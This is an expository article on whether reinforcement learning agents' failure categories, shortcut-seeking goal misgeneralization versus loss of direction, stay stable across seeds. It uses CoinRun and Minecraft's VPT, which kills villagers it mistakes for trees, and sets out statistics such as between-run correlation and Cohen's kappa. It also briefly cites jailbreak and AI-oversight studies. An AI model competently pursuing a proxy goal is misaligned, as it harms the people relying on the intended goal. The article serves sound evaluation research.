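# Stability of Agent Failure Categories Across Training Seeds and Checkpoints

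## Trained agents, distribution shift and kinds of failure

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The program, called the agent, receives observations from an environment, chooses actions and collects a numerical reward. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that it takes the rewarded actions more often. In deep reinforcement learning the agent is a neural network, and its behaviour depends on the values of its weights, often several million of them. An agent that does well in training may still fail when conditions change. Researchers sort these failures into categories because an agent that wanders aimlessly poses different dangers from one that skilfully pursues the wrong goal. But a category that fits one trained agent may not fit another that the same developers train in the same way.

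### The CoinRun agent

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to measure how well agents cope with levels they have not seen. The character starts at the far left of each level, and the only reward comes from collecting a single coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle kills the character. The game generates each level from a number, so researchers can train agents on as many levels as they want.

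Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where a coin always lay beside the wall at the right-hand end. The agent learned to get there reliably. When they moved the coin to random reachable spots, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. During training, going to the coin and going right had led to the same place, so the reward favoured neither.

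A *policy* is the trained system viewed as a fixed rule from observations to actions. This agent's policy is one set of weights that turns a picture of the screen into a move. The *training recipe* is everything the developers choose before training starts. Langosco and colleagues' recipe included the levels with the coin at the end, the network design, a standard algorithm called proximal policy optimization, its settings, and a training length of 200 million time steps. A *training run* is one execution of the recipe from start to finish, and it yields one final policy. Each of their runs took about 30 hours on a graphics processor (GPU). A *checkpoint* is the set of weights saved at one point during a run.

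In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different algorithm and a network with memory, which the original lacked. From each of ten runs, they took the checkpoint with the best average reward during training, tested it on 1,000 episodes, and averaged the results over the ten. Like the original agents, theirs tended to ignore a coin in the middle of the level. They scored almost the same when the coin was invisible, so they probably collected coins only by bumping into them. Because two different training setups led to the same behaviour, there is good evidence that the task itself encourages it. However, since the results are averaged over ten policies, we can't tell whether one of them behaved differently.

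*Distribution shift* is a difference between training and testing conditions. In CoinRun, moving the coin creates a shift, but using a new level does not if the same generator produces it with the coin in its usual place.

### What a seed fixes and what it leaves open

Two training runs of the same recipe usually produce different policies because training uses random numbers. A computer generates these numbers with a formula that needs a starting value, called the *seed*, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Depending on the training code, the sequence can determine the network's initial weights, the order in which the algorithm samples its data, the agent's random exploratory actions, and chance events in the environment. In CoinRun, each level is also generated from its own seed. "Five seeds" in a paper may therefore mean five networks with different initial weights trained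 on the same levels, or five such networks each trained on a different set of levels.

Training can give different results even when every random seed is fixed. Computers round the numbers they add, so the sum of a long list depends slightly on the order of addition, and a GPU adding many partial sums in parallel does not always combine them in the same order. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), a study of this effect in image generators, cites work by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single bit in the initial weights led to a vastly different final model. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2018), a page in the deep-learning library's manual, states that identical seeds do not guarantee identical results across releases or platforms, or between a GPU and a CPU.

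Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how individual sources of randomness affected an agent that learned the Atari game Breakout. When they fixed the seed of every random process and made the GPU's arithmetic deterministic, five runs were identical, down to the weights. They then varied one source at a time, again for five runs each. The standard deviation of the final scores was 43.61% of their mean when the initial weights varied, 16.85% when the exploratory actions varied, 12.41% when all seeds were fixed and only the GPU's order of addition varied, and 6.69% when the data samples varied.

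They attribute the last figure to a cascade. Rounding differences were too small to change any action for tens of thousands of steps. Once one action differed, the two agents saw different things, learned from different data, and diverged. A supervised network trained on a fixed dataset doesn't have this feedback loop, because its outputs don't affect the data it learns from.

These percentages are rough because they come from five runs per group on one game, and Nagarajan and colleagues could not statistically distinguish the effect of initial weights from that of exploration. They also describe scores, and two agents with the same score can fail in quite different ways. Still, initial weights plausibly affect scores more than hardware does. *On the Design Space of Discrete Diffusion Online Adaptation for Molecular Optimization* (2026) reports a similar result in a distant field, where variation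 between seeds exceeded hardware drift in every comparison the researchers inspected. Changing the seed is therefore a reasonable way to sample another policy from the same training recipe, but reusing a seed does not reliably reproduce the old policy.

### Pursuing the wrong target and losing direction

Langosco and colleagues distinguished two ways an agent can fail under distribution shift. In *goal misgeneralization*, the agent keeps the skills it learned in training but uses them for something other than the intended goal, as when the CoinRun agent clears every obstacle but runs past the coin. In a *capability generalization failure*, the agent no longer does anything sensible. They consider the first more dangerous because a competent agent with a wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incompetent one merely causes accidents.

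An example from Shah and colleagues supports this on a small scale. Their agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they turned its visual input upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it faithfully, accumulated penalties and scored far below what random movement would have earned.

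The plainer names *shortcut failure* and *loss of direction* correspond roughly to the two types. In a shortcut failure, the agent competently pursues a feature that merely coincided with the intended goal in training. In a loss of direction, the agent no longer heads for any consistent target and instead freezes, loops or wanders. The second match is looser than the first because Langosco and colleagues counted a capability failure in CoinRun whenever the agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level. That definition includes an agent that runs to the right and dies by mistiming a jump, even though it never lost its direction.

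The frequency of capability failures comes from the training levels, where the coin was usually at the end, and the frequency of goal misgeneralization comes from the test levels, where the coin could be anywhere. The two frequencies therefore do not show what share of the test failures were of each kind.

Definitions of goal misgeneralization also differ. Shah and colleagues use the term only if the agent could also have achieved the intended goal in the test setting. They would test this by checking whether a little extra training brings out that ability. An agent that skilfully runs to the end of the level but could not have reached the coin shows goal misgeneralization under the first definition and a capability failure under theirs.

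Other researchers look for the proxy directly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) scores each policy on both the true goal and the suspected proxy, which is not used in training. A low true score with a high proxy score suggests a shortcut. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) place maze agents before two objects and record which one each agent reaches first, or that it reaches neither within 200 steps. These counts are easy to collect and to repeat on a second policy, but they require guessing the proxy in advance, and the guess can be slightly wrong. For example, "go right" and "go to the end wall" both describe the CoinRun agent's behavior. Langosco and colleagues separated the two by making the wall permeable, and the agent passed through it all 114 times it got there.

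### The agents-and-devices test

To make the distinction formal, Langosco and colleagues borrowed a test from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). The test compares two explanations of a trajectory, the record of what a system observed and did. In one, the system is an agent that seeks a goal. In the other, it is a device that reacts mechanically to what it currently observes. Orseau and colleagues do the calculation as follows in a grid world, where a system moves one square at a time.

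1. List the possible goals, for example four coloured balloons, and work out the best moves towards each one from every square.
2. For each goal, compute how probable the observed moves would be for a system that usually makes a best move and sometimes errs. Average over all error rates and then over the goals. The result is p_agt, the probability of the trajectory under the agent explanation.
3. Describe a device as a table that assigns an action to each combination of the last move and the kind of square ahead (empty, wall, red balloon and so on). Average over all such tables, again allowing for errors, to obtain p_dev.
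4. Give both explanations equal odds at the start and apply Bayes' rule: P(agent) = p_agt / (p_agt + p_dev).

The averaging penalizes complicated explanations. A device that behaves differently in many situations needs many entries in its table, and each entry lowers its probability. Running in circles needs few entries, so something that does this is classified as a device. Something that walks straight to a balloon is classified as an agent. So is something that takes 66 steps to reach one when 36 would have been enough, because the device explanation fits that long route even less well than the agent explanation does.

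Langosco and colleagues then defined goal misgeneralization as low test reward together with p_agt greater than p_dev, on average over the policy's trajectories. They tested this definition on four kinds of behaviour in a 20-by-20 grid. The middle columns below give negative logarithms, so a smaller number means a better explanation.

| Behaviour | Agent explanation | Device explanation | P(agent) |
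|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path to the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest path to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random moves from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Shortest path to the goal wherever it lies | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test classified all four correctly. But the researchers generated these trajectories by rule, as clear examples of each type, rather than taking them from a trained network, so the result shows that the formula can separate the types when they are pure. The researchers did not apply the formula to the CoinRun agent, and they concede that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that it is hard to draw up a sensible list of possible goals.

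The random walker also got its "device" label by a small margin, because neither explanation fits it well. Orseau and colleagues found the same with 100 random steps, which scored 0.92 for a device and 0.08 for an agent. The classification is more decisive for a system that loops than for one that wanders, although both have lost direction.

Real failures are often mixed. In one trajectory from Orseau and colleagues, the system heads towards the magenta balloon, then turns to the green one midway. The device explanation scores much higher if the calculation allows only one goal per trajectory, but the agent explanation scores higher if the goal can change. Langosco and colleagues did not allow changes of goal.

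An agent that heads for a proxy and then gets stuck is harder still to label. Suppose a system walks 20 squares down a corridor, on the shortest route to one of four goals, with the other three behind it. Under the 2018 formulas, the agent explanation gives this walk a probability of 1/84 and the device explanation 1/1,771, so P(agent) is about 95%. The route then turns a corner, but the system keeps pushing against the wall ahead. Every push is an error for a goal-seeker, while a fixed table predicts it perfectly. After two pushes P(agent) has fallen to about 8%, and after ten the device explanation leads by more than 400 million to one. The label therefore depends on how long the episode continues after the system gets stuck, even though the 20 purposeful steps are still in the record. It depends just as much on the list of possible goals. Langosco and colleagues counted every accessible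 square as a possible goal, and on that list a system that walks to a corner and stays there may look as if it has reached its goal.

They saw such a case in a game where the agent collects keys to open chests. Their agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. An observer who had not guessed the target could easily have classified the agent as stuck.

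So a failure category depends on both the policy and the rule that assigns the category, even for a single policy. Retraining adds a second source of doubt. Shah and colleagues list random initialization among the factors that determine which of several equally successful policies a training run produces. Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour they describe is consistent across multiple random seeds, but they give no breakdown by run. Brown and Young trained each of their maze agents with only one seed. If the developers retrained the CoinRun agent with the same recipe and a new seed, would the same categories describe its failures?

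## Whether a failure taxonomy describes a task, a recipe or a policy

VPT, an agent that plays Minecraft, usually starts an episode by running to the nearest tree and chopping it. In *Interpretability in Action* (2024), Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues placed a villager in brown clothes under some leaves and logs, with invisible blocks around it to keep it from walking away. In roughly 30% of episodes, the agent punched the villager to death, which takes about 20 punches. The researchers count this as goal misgeneralization because the agent seems to mistake the villager for a tree trunk and attacks it as competently as it chops wood.

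Suppose an evaluator enters "attacks villagers that look like trees, 30%" in a table of failures. The same numbers support very different forecasts depending on how the table is read. On the *task reading*, it lists the ways any agent can fail in the environment. On the *recipe reading*, it describes how agents trained with one recipe fail. On the *policy reading*, it describes only one set of weights.

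### The case for each reading

The best argument for the task reading is that an environment limits what can go wrong. A CoinRun agent can miss the coin, hit an obstacle or get stuck, but it can't fail in many other ways. If the environment determines the categories, agents with little in common should fail alike. *Memphis* (2026) contains some evidence that they do. The researchers took four failures from a model's real-world attempt at a job and looked for them in 30 simulated trials, half by the language model Sol and half by another, Opus. They labelled the trials themselves and also had two language models label them blind. In every set of labels except the researchers' own for Sol, the most common failure was giving up a search. But the four categories came from the earlier attempt, so the design made it likely that both models would fit the same list.

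An environment also permits many failures that a given agent never commits, and it doesn't determine how often the agent commits the rest. Minecraft lets an agent attack villagers, but nothing in the game sets the rate at 30%. In an older simulator with different code, 14 of Sol's 16 trials failed because it improvised stands for equipment, and the same failure recurred in the newer simulator. *Memphis* concludes that the failures most likely come from the agent. But Sol is a single trained model, so these trials can't show whether its recipe or its particular weights are responsible.

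There is a causal argument for reading a failure taxonomy as a description of the recipe, since every new run on the CoinRun training levels faces the same ambiguity between the coin and the end of the level. This reading also fits what researchers usually want to know. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a single trained model (the artifact) from the procedure that created it, and points out that researchers often draw conclusions about the procedure from experiments on a single artifact.

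They also supply the strongest objection. They trained the language model BERT 25 times, changing only the initial weights and the order of the data, and tested how well each version identified whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy hardly varied, at 62.6 ± 1.2%. They also measured gender bias, as the correlation between each model's tendency to link an occupation to one gender and that occupation's actual gender split. It ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Some of this spread came from the small classifiers they trained on top of BERT, but a large part came from BERT's own seed. Someone who tested only one of the 25 could have concluded that the recipe was strongly biased or almost unbiased. Some recipes are more uniform. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a comparison of robot policies, the seeds of one recipe differed no more than chance would explain, while those of another differed in whether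 the arm started moving at all.

The obvious argument for the policy reading is that the evaluator tested these weights and no others. Developers can copy weights exactly, so they can deploy the same policy the evaluator tested. Precedents in psychology also support this reading. Smith and Little (2018), in *Small is beautiful*, point out that Ebbinghaus discovered his law of forgetting by testing only himself, and that Fechner did most of his work on perception the same way. Both results have held up for more than a century. Smith and Little treat each individual as a complete experiment, so a study of three people contains three replications.

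However, Ebbinghaus's finding is a law because it also holds for other people. *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* explains that many observations of one person can give enough statistical power for conclusions about that person, but a sample of one cannot support conclusions about a population. Vision science, Smith and Little's preferred example, can use few participants partly because people differ little on its measurements, but no one can assume that trained agents differ as little.

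Jucys and colleagues accept the objection. They compare themselves to "a behavioral biology lab with a single rat" and doubt whether their analysis would transfer to another checkpoint. They think that if someone retrained VPT many times with different initial weights, the resulting agents could well treat the villager differently. But they reply that one agent is enough for their aim, which was to show that existing interpretability techniques can uncover something about a complex agent. Their findings also give other researchers ideas to test on similar agents. One could add that a single agent shows that this recipe can produce a policy that kills villagers, though not how often it does.

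They briefly tried a second agent, STEVE-1, and easily got it to chop village houses, so they suspect that this type of behaviour is common. But STEVE-1 is an extension of VPT that follows written instructions, so it is not independent of the first agent.

### Three senses of stability

Retraining can help decide between the readings, but "the failures stayed the same" can mean three things.

*Inventory stability* means that the same failure categories appear in every run. If ten retrained CoinRun agents all sometimes ran past the coin and all sometimes got stuck, that list of failures would describe the recipe. If agents from very different recipes also produced the list, that would support reading it as a description of the task. A single run with different categories refutes inventory stability, however many earlier runs agreed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal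 Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained 512 maze agents that differed only in their seeds. Just one of them strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly capable. If one run in 512 produces such an agent, an evaluator who retrains ten times will miss it about 98% of the time.

*Share stability* means that each category accounts for about the same share of failures in every run. This supports a stronger form of the recipe reading, in which the percentages carry over to the next run as well as the category names. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports results for a program-writing language model trained with three seeds under each of several rules for filtering the training tests. Under the strictest rule, the programs failed by exceeding a resource limit on 17.3 ± 1.3% of hard problems, compared with 8.7 ± 0.9% without filtering. The gap between the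 recipes is several times the spread between seeds, so the percentages seem to describe the recipe here. However, the comparison has only three seeds per rule and two very broad categories, resource limits and wrong answers.

*Case stability* means that the same test case produces the same category of failure in every run. If one CoinRun level made every retrained agent run past the coin, and another made every agent get stuck, then the level and the recipe would together determine the category of failure, and any one policy could represent the others. Case stability is a stricter condition than equal shares of each category, because two agents may both take the shortcut in half of their failures but do so on different levels.

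Even a single policy can behave differently when it runs the same case again. VPT, for example, samples its actions from a probability distribution. When Jucys and colleagues placed two villagers under leaves at equal distances, the agent went left in about half of roughly 100 episodes, went right in most of the others, and ignored both villagers in a few. In another test, they gave the agent enough logs to make a crafting table. On the first try, it picked up the logs, dropped them and went to find a tree. It took over 500 more episodes for them to see this again. An evaluator therefore has to repeat a case on one policy before attributing a difference to retraining.

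If none of the three kinds of stability holds, only the policy reading is left.

### Two recipes with the same pooled table

Suppose developers train ten policies with recipe A and ten with recipe B, then collect 100 failures from each policy.

| | Recipe A: shortcut / loss of direction | Recipe B: shortcut / loss of direction |
|---|---|---|
| Each of policies 1–5 | 50 / 50 | 100 / 0 |
| Each of policies 6–10 | 50 / 50 | 0 / 100 |
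| All ten pooled | 500 / 500 | 500 / 500 |

A paper that printed only the bottom row would make the recipes look identical. If these ten runs are typical and the developers train an eleventh policy, they should expect about half of its failures to be shortcuts under recipe A, and either all or none under recipe B. The probability that the first failure is a shortcut is one half under both recipes, but the probability that the first ten all are is about one in a thousand for A and one in two for B.

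Smith and Little describe the same problem in research on learning. If people jump from failure to success through sudden insight, but each at a different time, the group average rises smoothly and looks like gradual learning, which no one did. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, found something similar in training runs. They trained the language model RoBERTa-large 59 times to recognize made-up answers. Most runs scored about 0.97, but 12 fell below the required 0.70, some of them close to guessing. Almost no run had a score equal to the mean, 0.884.

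The *between-run correlation*, written ρ, separates recipe A from recipe B:

ρ = Var(p_s) / (p̄(1 − p̄))

Here p_s is the category's rate in run s, in this case the fraction of that run's failures that are shortcuts. The mean of these rates over the runs is p̄, and Var(p_s) is their average squared distance from p̄. The denominator is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p̄. It is also the largest value Var(p_s) can take, so ρ lies between 0 and 1.

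- In recipe A, every p_s is 0.5. The rates never depart from their mean, so Var(p_s) = 0 and ρ = 0 / 0.25 = 0.
- In recipe B, five rates are 1 and five are 0. Each lies 0.5 from the mean, so Var(p_s) = 0.25 and ρ = 0.25 / 0.25 = 1.

Most recipes presumably fall in between. If five policies took the shortcut in 70% of their failures and five in 30%, Var(p_s) would be 0.04 and ρ would be 0.16. If failures within a run are otherwise independent, the probability that a new policy that has just failed by shortcut will also do so at its next failure is p̄ + ρ(1 − p̄). That is 0.5 for recipe A, 0.58 for the mixed recipe and 1 for recipe B. For the resource-limit failures in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, counted per problem attempted, the published mean and spread give a ρ of only about 0.001.

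Population geneticists have long used a ratio of this form, the fixation index, to measure differences between groups (*Assessment of the Global Variance Effective Size of Subdivided Populations*). Buzbas and Devezer (2026), in *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable*, apply the formula to repeated experiments. A vague theory allows many versions of its test, each with its own chance of confirming the result, so they interpret a large ρ as a sign that the theory is underspecified. They note that badly executed experiments can also raise ρ. By analogy, a large ρ for a failure category suggests that the training recipe underspecifies that behaviour.

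Two of their results apply to training runs. First, a policy's rate may be far from the recipe's mean, however many episodes an evaluator runs on that policy. Under the mixed recipe, the measured rate for a single policy approaches either 70% or 30% as episodes accumulate, although the recipe's mean is 50%. The standard deviation of a single-policy estimate of the mean cannot fall below √(ρp̄(1 − p̄)), which here is 20 percentage points. Second, an evaluator who records only one failure from each of many policies cannot estimate ρ, because recipes A and B both produce what looks like a series of coin tosses. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) uses the same kind of correlation to study methods that make a model forget part of its training data. When the correlation is above zero, repeating the forgetting step on one trained model is not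 enough, and researchers need more training seeds.

The formula can overestimate ρ in small samples. Ten policies from recipe A with only ten failures each would typically show a ρ of around 0.1, because chance alone makes their observed rates differ. ρ also does not measure case stability, since it is 0 for recipe A whether its policies take the shortcut on the same levels or on different ones.

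### Who needs which reading

Someone about to deploy one policy needs the policy reading. The best evidence comes from testing those weights, and another run's failures mainly suggest what to look for. A high ρ can help if freezing is tolerable but pursuing the wrong target is not, because developers using recipe B can train several policies, test them and discard those that pursue the wrong target. They can't do this with recipe A, because its policies don't differ in how they fail. But if they deploy a recipe B policy without testing it, there is an even chance that all its failures will involve pursuing the wrong target.

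Someone comparing recipes needs to know what the next run will probably be like. Choi and colleagues point out that people can decide whether to deploy a model by checking it, but need the failure rate across runs to decide whether its recipe is worth adopting. In the documentation of 300 fine-tuned language models, they found three that reported results from more than one run and none that reported how often runs failed. In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) measure the spread in scores between training runs separately from the spread between repeated trials of one fixed policy. They also calculate the average score of the worst runs, since a recipe with a good median can still produce a few terrible policies. For failure categories, the equivalent is to publish the counts for each run instead of pooling them.

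Confusing the readings does the most harm when developers retrain after a fix. Suppose a policy keeps taking a shortcut. The developers change the training levels, retrain from scratch, and find that the new policy fails only by losing direction. If the old recipe was like A, the change probably had an effect. If it was like B, retraining with a new seed and no fix would have produced the same result half the time.

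Sellam and colleagues tested a remedy for gender bias in two ways, using text with randomly swapped pronouns. They first gave each of their 25 models 50,000 additional training steps on this text, and the average bias correlation fell from 0.423 to 0.261. Because they could compare each model before and after, the improvement was clear despite the large differences between seeds (p = 0.001). They then trained 25 new models from scratch on the altered text. These averaged 0.192, apparently a further improvement, but the models could not be paired with the earlier ones, and the additional gain could have been chance (p = 0.132). Continuing from existing weights is therefore the easier way to see whether a fix works on a given policy, but it doesn't show that the fix will work when included in a new training run.

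Choi and colleagues treat a recipe changed to reduce failures as a new recipe that needs its own evidence. Using a recipe on new data also requires new evidence. Their procedure for training BERT-base reached the required score in all 59 runs on question-answering data, but missed it in 20 of 29 runs on dialogue data.

### Broad and narrow categories

What a failure taxonomy describes depends on how finely the evaluator sorts the failures. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained maze agents to reach a yellow line, then gave them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Most went for the gem, so "follows colour instead of shape" would be a fairly stable description. But a screen produces yellow from red and green, and an agent can learn to find the line through either channel. Offered a red line and a green line, the agents split about evenly between them, and many showed no strong preference.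 Although the agents differed only in seed, "relies on the red channel" describes some of them and "relies on the green channel" describes others.

If narrow categories are perfectly stable, with the same shares and the same cases in every run, merging them into broader ones keeps them stable. But if an evaluator merges everything into "failure", every policy that fails, including all ten from recipe B, has 100% of its failures in that category, and the evaluator can no longer distinguish a policy that freezes from one that pursues the wrong target. Choi and colleagues found the same problem with pass marks. When they set the required score at the level of guessing, three recipes all looked acceptable, and differences appeared only at higher marks.

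Merging categories can make imperfect stability look worse. Suppose half the policies loop in 40% of their failures, freeze in 40% and take a shortcut in 20%, while for the other half the shares are 10%, 10% and 80%. For looping alone, ρ is 0.12. For loss of direction, which combines looping and freezing, it is 0.36, because policies that loop more also freeze more. An evaluator should therefore calculate ρ for the categories that matter to the decision and not assume that broader ones are more stable.

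The same issue applies to VPT. The broad category "attacks things that resemble its usual targets" may well describe many Minecraft agents, and the chopped village houses fit it. But it doesn't help predict whether a retrained VPT would kill the villager under the leaves. Predicting that requires the narrower category, and the 30% figure comes from one set of weights.

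## How to measure whether two policies fail alike

The between-run correlation ρ compares how often policies fail in a given way. Measuring case stability requires comparing their failures level by level. Suppose an evaluator runs two retrained CoinRun agents on the same levels, finds 100 levels that both agents fail, and sorts each failure into one of two categories.

| | Policy 2: shortcut | Policy 2: loss of direction | Total |
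|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1: shortcut | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Policy 1: loss of direction | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The policies fail in the same way on 70 levels. But two unrelated policies with these totals would also agree fairly often. Chance alone would make both take the shortcut on 0.55 × 0.55 = 30.25% of levels and both lose direction on 0.45 × 0.45 = 20.25%, which adds up to 50.5%. *Cohen's κ* (kappa), a statistic from 1960 for comparing two people who label the same items, removes this chance agreement:

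κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. Here κ = (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) ≈ 0.39. A κ of 1 means the two policies have the same category on every level, and 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance.

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, prove that when both policies have the same totals, κ can be read as the fraction of levels on which one policy copies the other. In this model, policy 2 copies policy 1's category on that fraction of levels and picks a category at random on the rest, with the same probabilities as policy 1. The two agents above therefore agree as often as if one had copied the other on 39% of levels.

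When the totals differ, κ can't reach 1. If policy 1 takes the shortcut on 80 levels and policy 2 on 50, they can agree on at most 70, and κ is at most 0.4 even if policy 1 also takes the shortcut on all 50 of policy 2's levels. κ is not useful under recipe B from the previous section, where each policy fails in only one way. It is 0 for two policies that fail in opposite ways and undefined (zero divided by zero) for two that fail in the same way. An evaluator should therefore publish the totals along with κ.

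A hundred levels are also too few for a precise estimate of κ. The usual large-sample formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.21 to 0.57 for the example. In Klein and colleagues' simulations, the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials, and they recommend at least 1,000. They compute intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples of trials from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recalculating κ for each sample to see how much it varies.

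With more than two policies, average pairwise agreement can be high even if the policies never all agree. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, notes that similarity between pairs doesn't imply similarity across the group. For example, if exactly one of ten policies differs from the other nine on each level, and each policy is the exception equally often, every pair agrees on 80% of levels even though no level produces the same category in all ten.

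### Error consistency

The table above omits levels that only one policy fails. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure that includes them, called *error consistency*, which is κ calculated from whether each answer was right or wrong. If two systems succeed on fractions p₁ and p₂ of the trials, they are expected to be both right or both wrong by chance on p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) of them. Two unrelated policies that each pass 90% of levels would therefore match on 82% by chance, and κ corrects for this.

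Researchers have used error consistency to compare image-recognition networks with one another and with people. On images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, error consistency was 0.33 between people but only 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. On line drawings, it was 0.79 between an 18-layer network and a 121-layer network from different design families, so networks with very different designs can fail on the same cases. However, the standard networks all learned from the same fixed collection of images, whereas a reinforcement learning agent's own actions affect what it learns from.

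Geirhos and colleagues also point out that similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for a similar strategy. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) identifies a more basic limitation for failure categories, which is that error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement. If two agents fail the same half of the levels, one always by freezing and the other always by running past the coin, their error consistency is 1. For multiple-choice questions, the paper proposes an alternative that treats different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every option. For agents, a simpler remedy is to add "success" to the table as a third category. But the resulting κ mixes agreement about which levels are hard with agreement about how to fail them, so it is best to report the two-category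 κ as well.

### Policies that vary between attempts

These measures assume that a policy does the same thing each time it runs on a given case. Suppose a policy samples its actions and, on every level, has a 70% chance of taking the shortcut and a 30% chance of losing direction. If an evaluator tests it twice, the two results agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of levels. This equals the agreement expected by chance, so κ between the policy and itself is zero.

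Real systems can vary nearly as much. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 536 failures from three multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents share a task. They reran each task three times with the same software and settings, including a temperature of zero, which is meant to make the model always choose its most probable next word. The original failure recurred in 68% of reruns, but only 41% of the failures recurred in all three. They required the specific mistake to match, so broad categories would probably have recurred more often. They also couldn't confirm that the company hosting the model had kept it unchanged. Still, if a retrained system reproduced 60% of the old system's failures under this test, that result should be compared with the 68% rate at which the old system repeated its own failures, rather than with 100%.

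The solution is to run each case several times and compare rates. If policy 1 takes the shortcut in 14 of 20 runs on a level, its rate on that level is 0.7. The evaluator then calculates the Pearson correlation between the two policies' rates across levels, which is high when both policies tend to take the shortcut more often on the same levels. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, use this method with 20 responses per prompt to test whether the same attacks work on retrained language models. Robot researchers also need repeated trials of each checkpoint, because no two physical trials start in exactly the same way.

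Geirhos and colleagues rightly reject correlation as a measure of agreement. If policy 2 takes the shortcut half as often as policy 1 on every level, the correlation is 1 even though the policies behave differently. Correlation shows whether the same cases provoke failures in both policies, but average failure rates are needed to show how often each policy fails.

### How labelling errors imitate instability

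Suppose two policies are identical and always fail in the same way on the same level, but the judge who labels the failures picks the wrong one of two categories 10% of the time, at random. The labels match if both are right or both are wrong:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

So identical policies appear to differ on 18% of cases. If the two categories are equally common, κ is 0.64. If one category really makes up 90% of failures, chance agreement is higher and κ drops to 0.39, the same as in the worked example. With an error rate of about 18%, two identical policies could produce that example's whole table.

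This calculation assumes that labelling errors are independent. If identical policies produce identical recordings, a judge may make the same mistake on both, and the labels will match more than 82% of the time. Labelling errors can therefore hide a difference as well as create one. A judge who calls every stationary agent "lost" will miss the difference between an agent that froze and one that stopped at the wrong target.

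### Spearman's correction

In 1904 Charles Spearman published a way to estimate what a correlation would be without measurement noise:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

The *reliability* of a policy's rates is the correlation between two independent measurements of them. Noise spreads the rates out without adding anything the two policies share, so it lowers the observed correlation. Dividing by the reliabilities corrects for this. Chang and colleagues obtain the reliabilities from split halves. For two game-playing agents, the procedure would go as follows.

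1. Run each policy 20 times on every level.
2. For each policy, calculate every level's shortcut rate from the odd-numbered runs, and again from the even-numbered runs.
3. Correlate the two sets of rates across levels. Suppose this gives 0.67 for policy 1 and 0.82 for policy 2.
4. Each half contains only 10 runs, so these figures understate the reliability of all 20. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2r / (1 + r), raises them to 0.8 and 0.9.
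5. Correlate the two policies' rates from all 20 runs. If the result is 0.72, the corrected correlation is 0.72 / √(0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.85.

About half of the apparent difference between these policies was noise. The same division works for κ with two categories that have equal totals, because κ then equals the Pearson correlation. Suppose the evaluator repeated the test and the labelling for each policy in the worked example, and the category matched on 82% of levels. The κ between the two runs of each policy would be 0.64, and the corrected κ between the two policies would be 0.39 / 0.64, or about 0.6.

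The correction is unreliable when the data are noisy. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize*, a paper on psychological tests, describes a simulation with realistic values in which the true correlation was 0.80. The corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, although no correlation can exceed 1. A similar problem arises if a policy takes the shortcut at nearly the same rate on every level. With almost no real variation between levels, the reliability is close to zero, and dividing by it magnifies the remaining noise.

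Shared errors cause a different problem. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error and its estimation* shows that Spearman's formula holds for simple additive errors only if they are uncorrelated, and that correlated errors can raise or lower a correlation. Suppose a judge always mistakes looping for a shortcut on levels with a certain background. The mistake appears in both halves of the data, so it makes the labels seem more reliable. It also appears in the labels for both policies, which makes the policies seem more alike, and Spearman's formula does not correct for this.

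Chang and colleagues worried that their automatic judge might repeat its errors on the near-identical responses of closely related models, so two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses by hand without knowing which model had written each one. Their labels showed the same pattern as the judge's, though they covered only four models.

Even a sound correction describes only long-run rates. Two identical policies that sample their actions may fail differently on any single attempt, even though their true correlation is 1 as long as their rates vary between levels.

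### How reliably judges apply failure taxonomies

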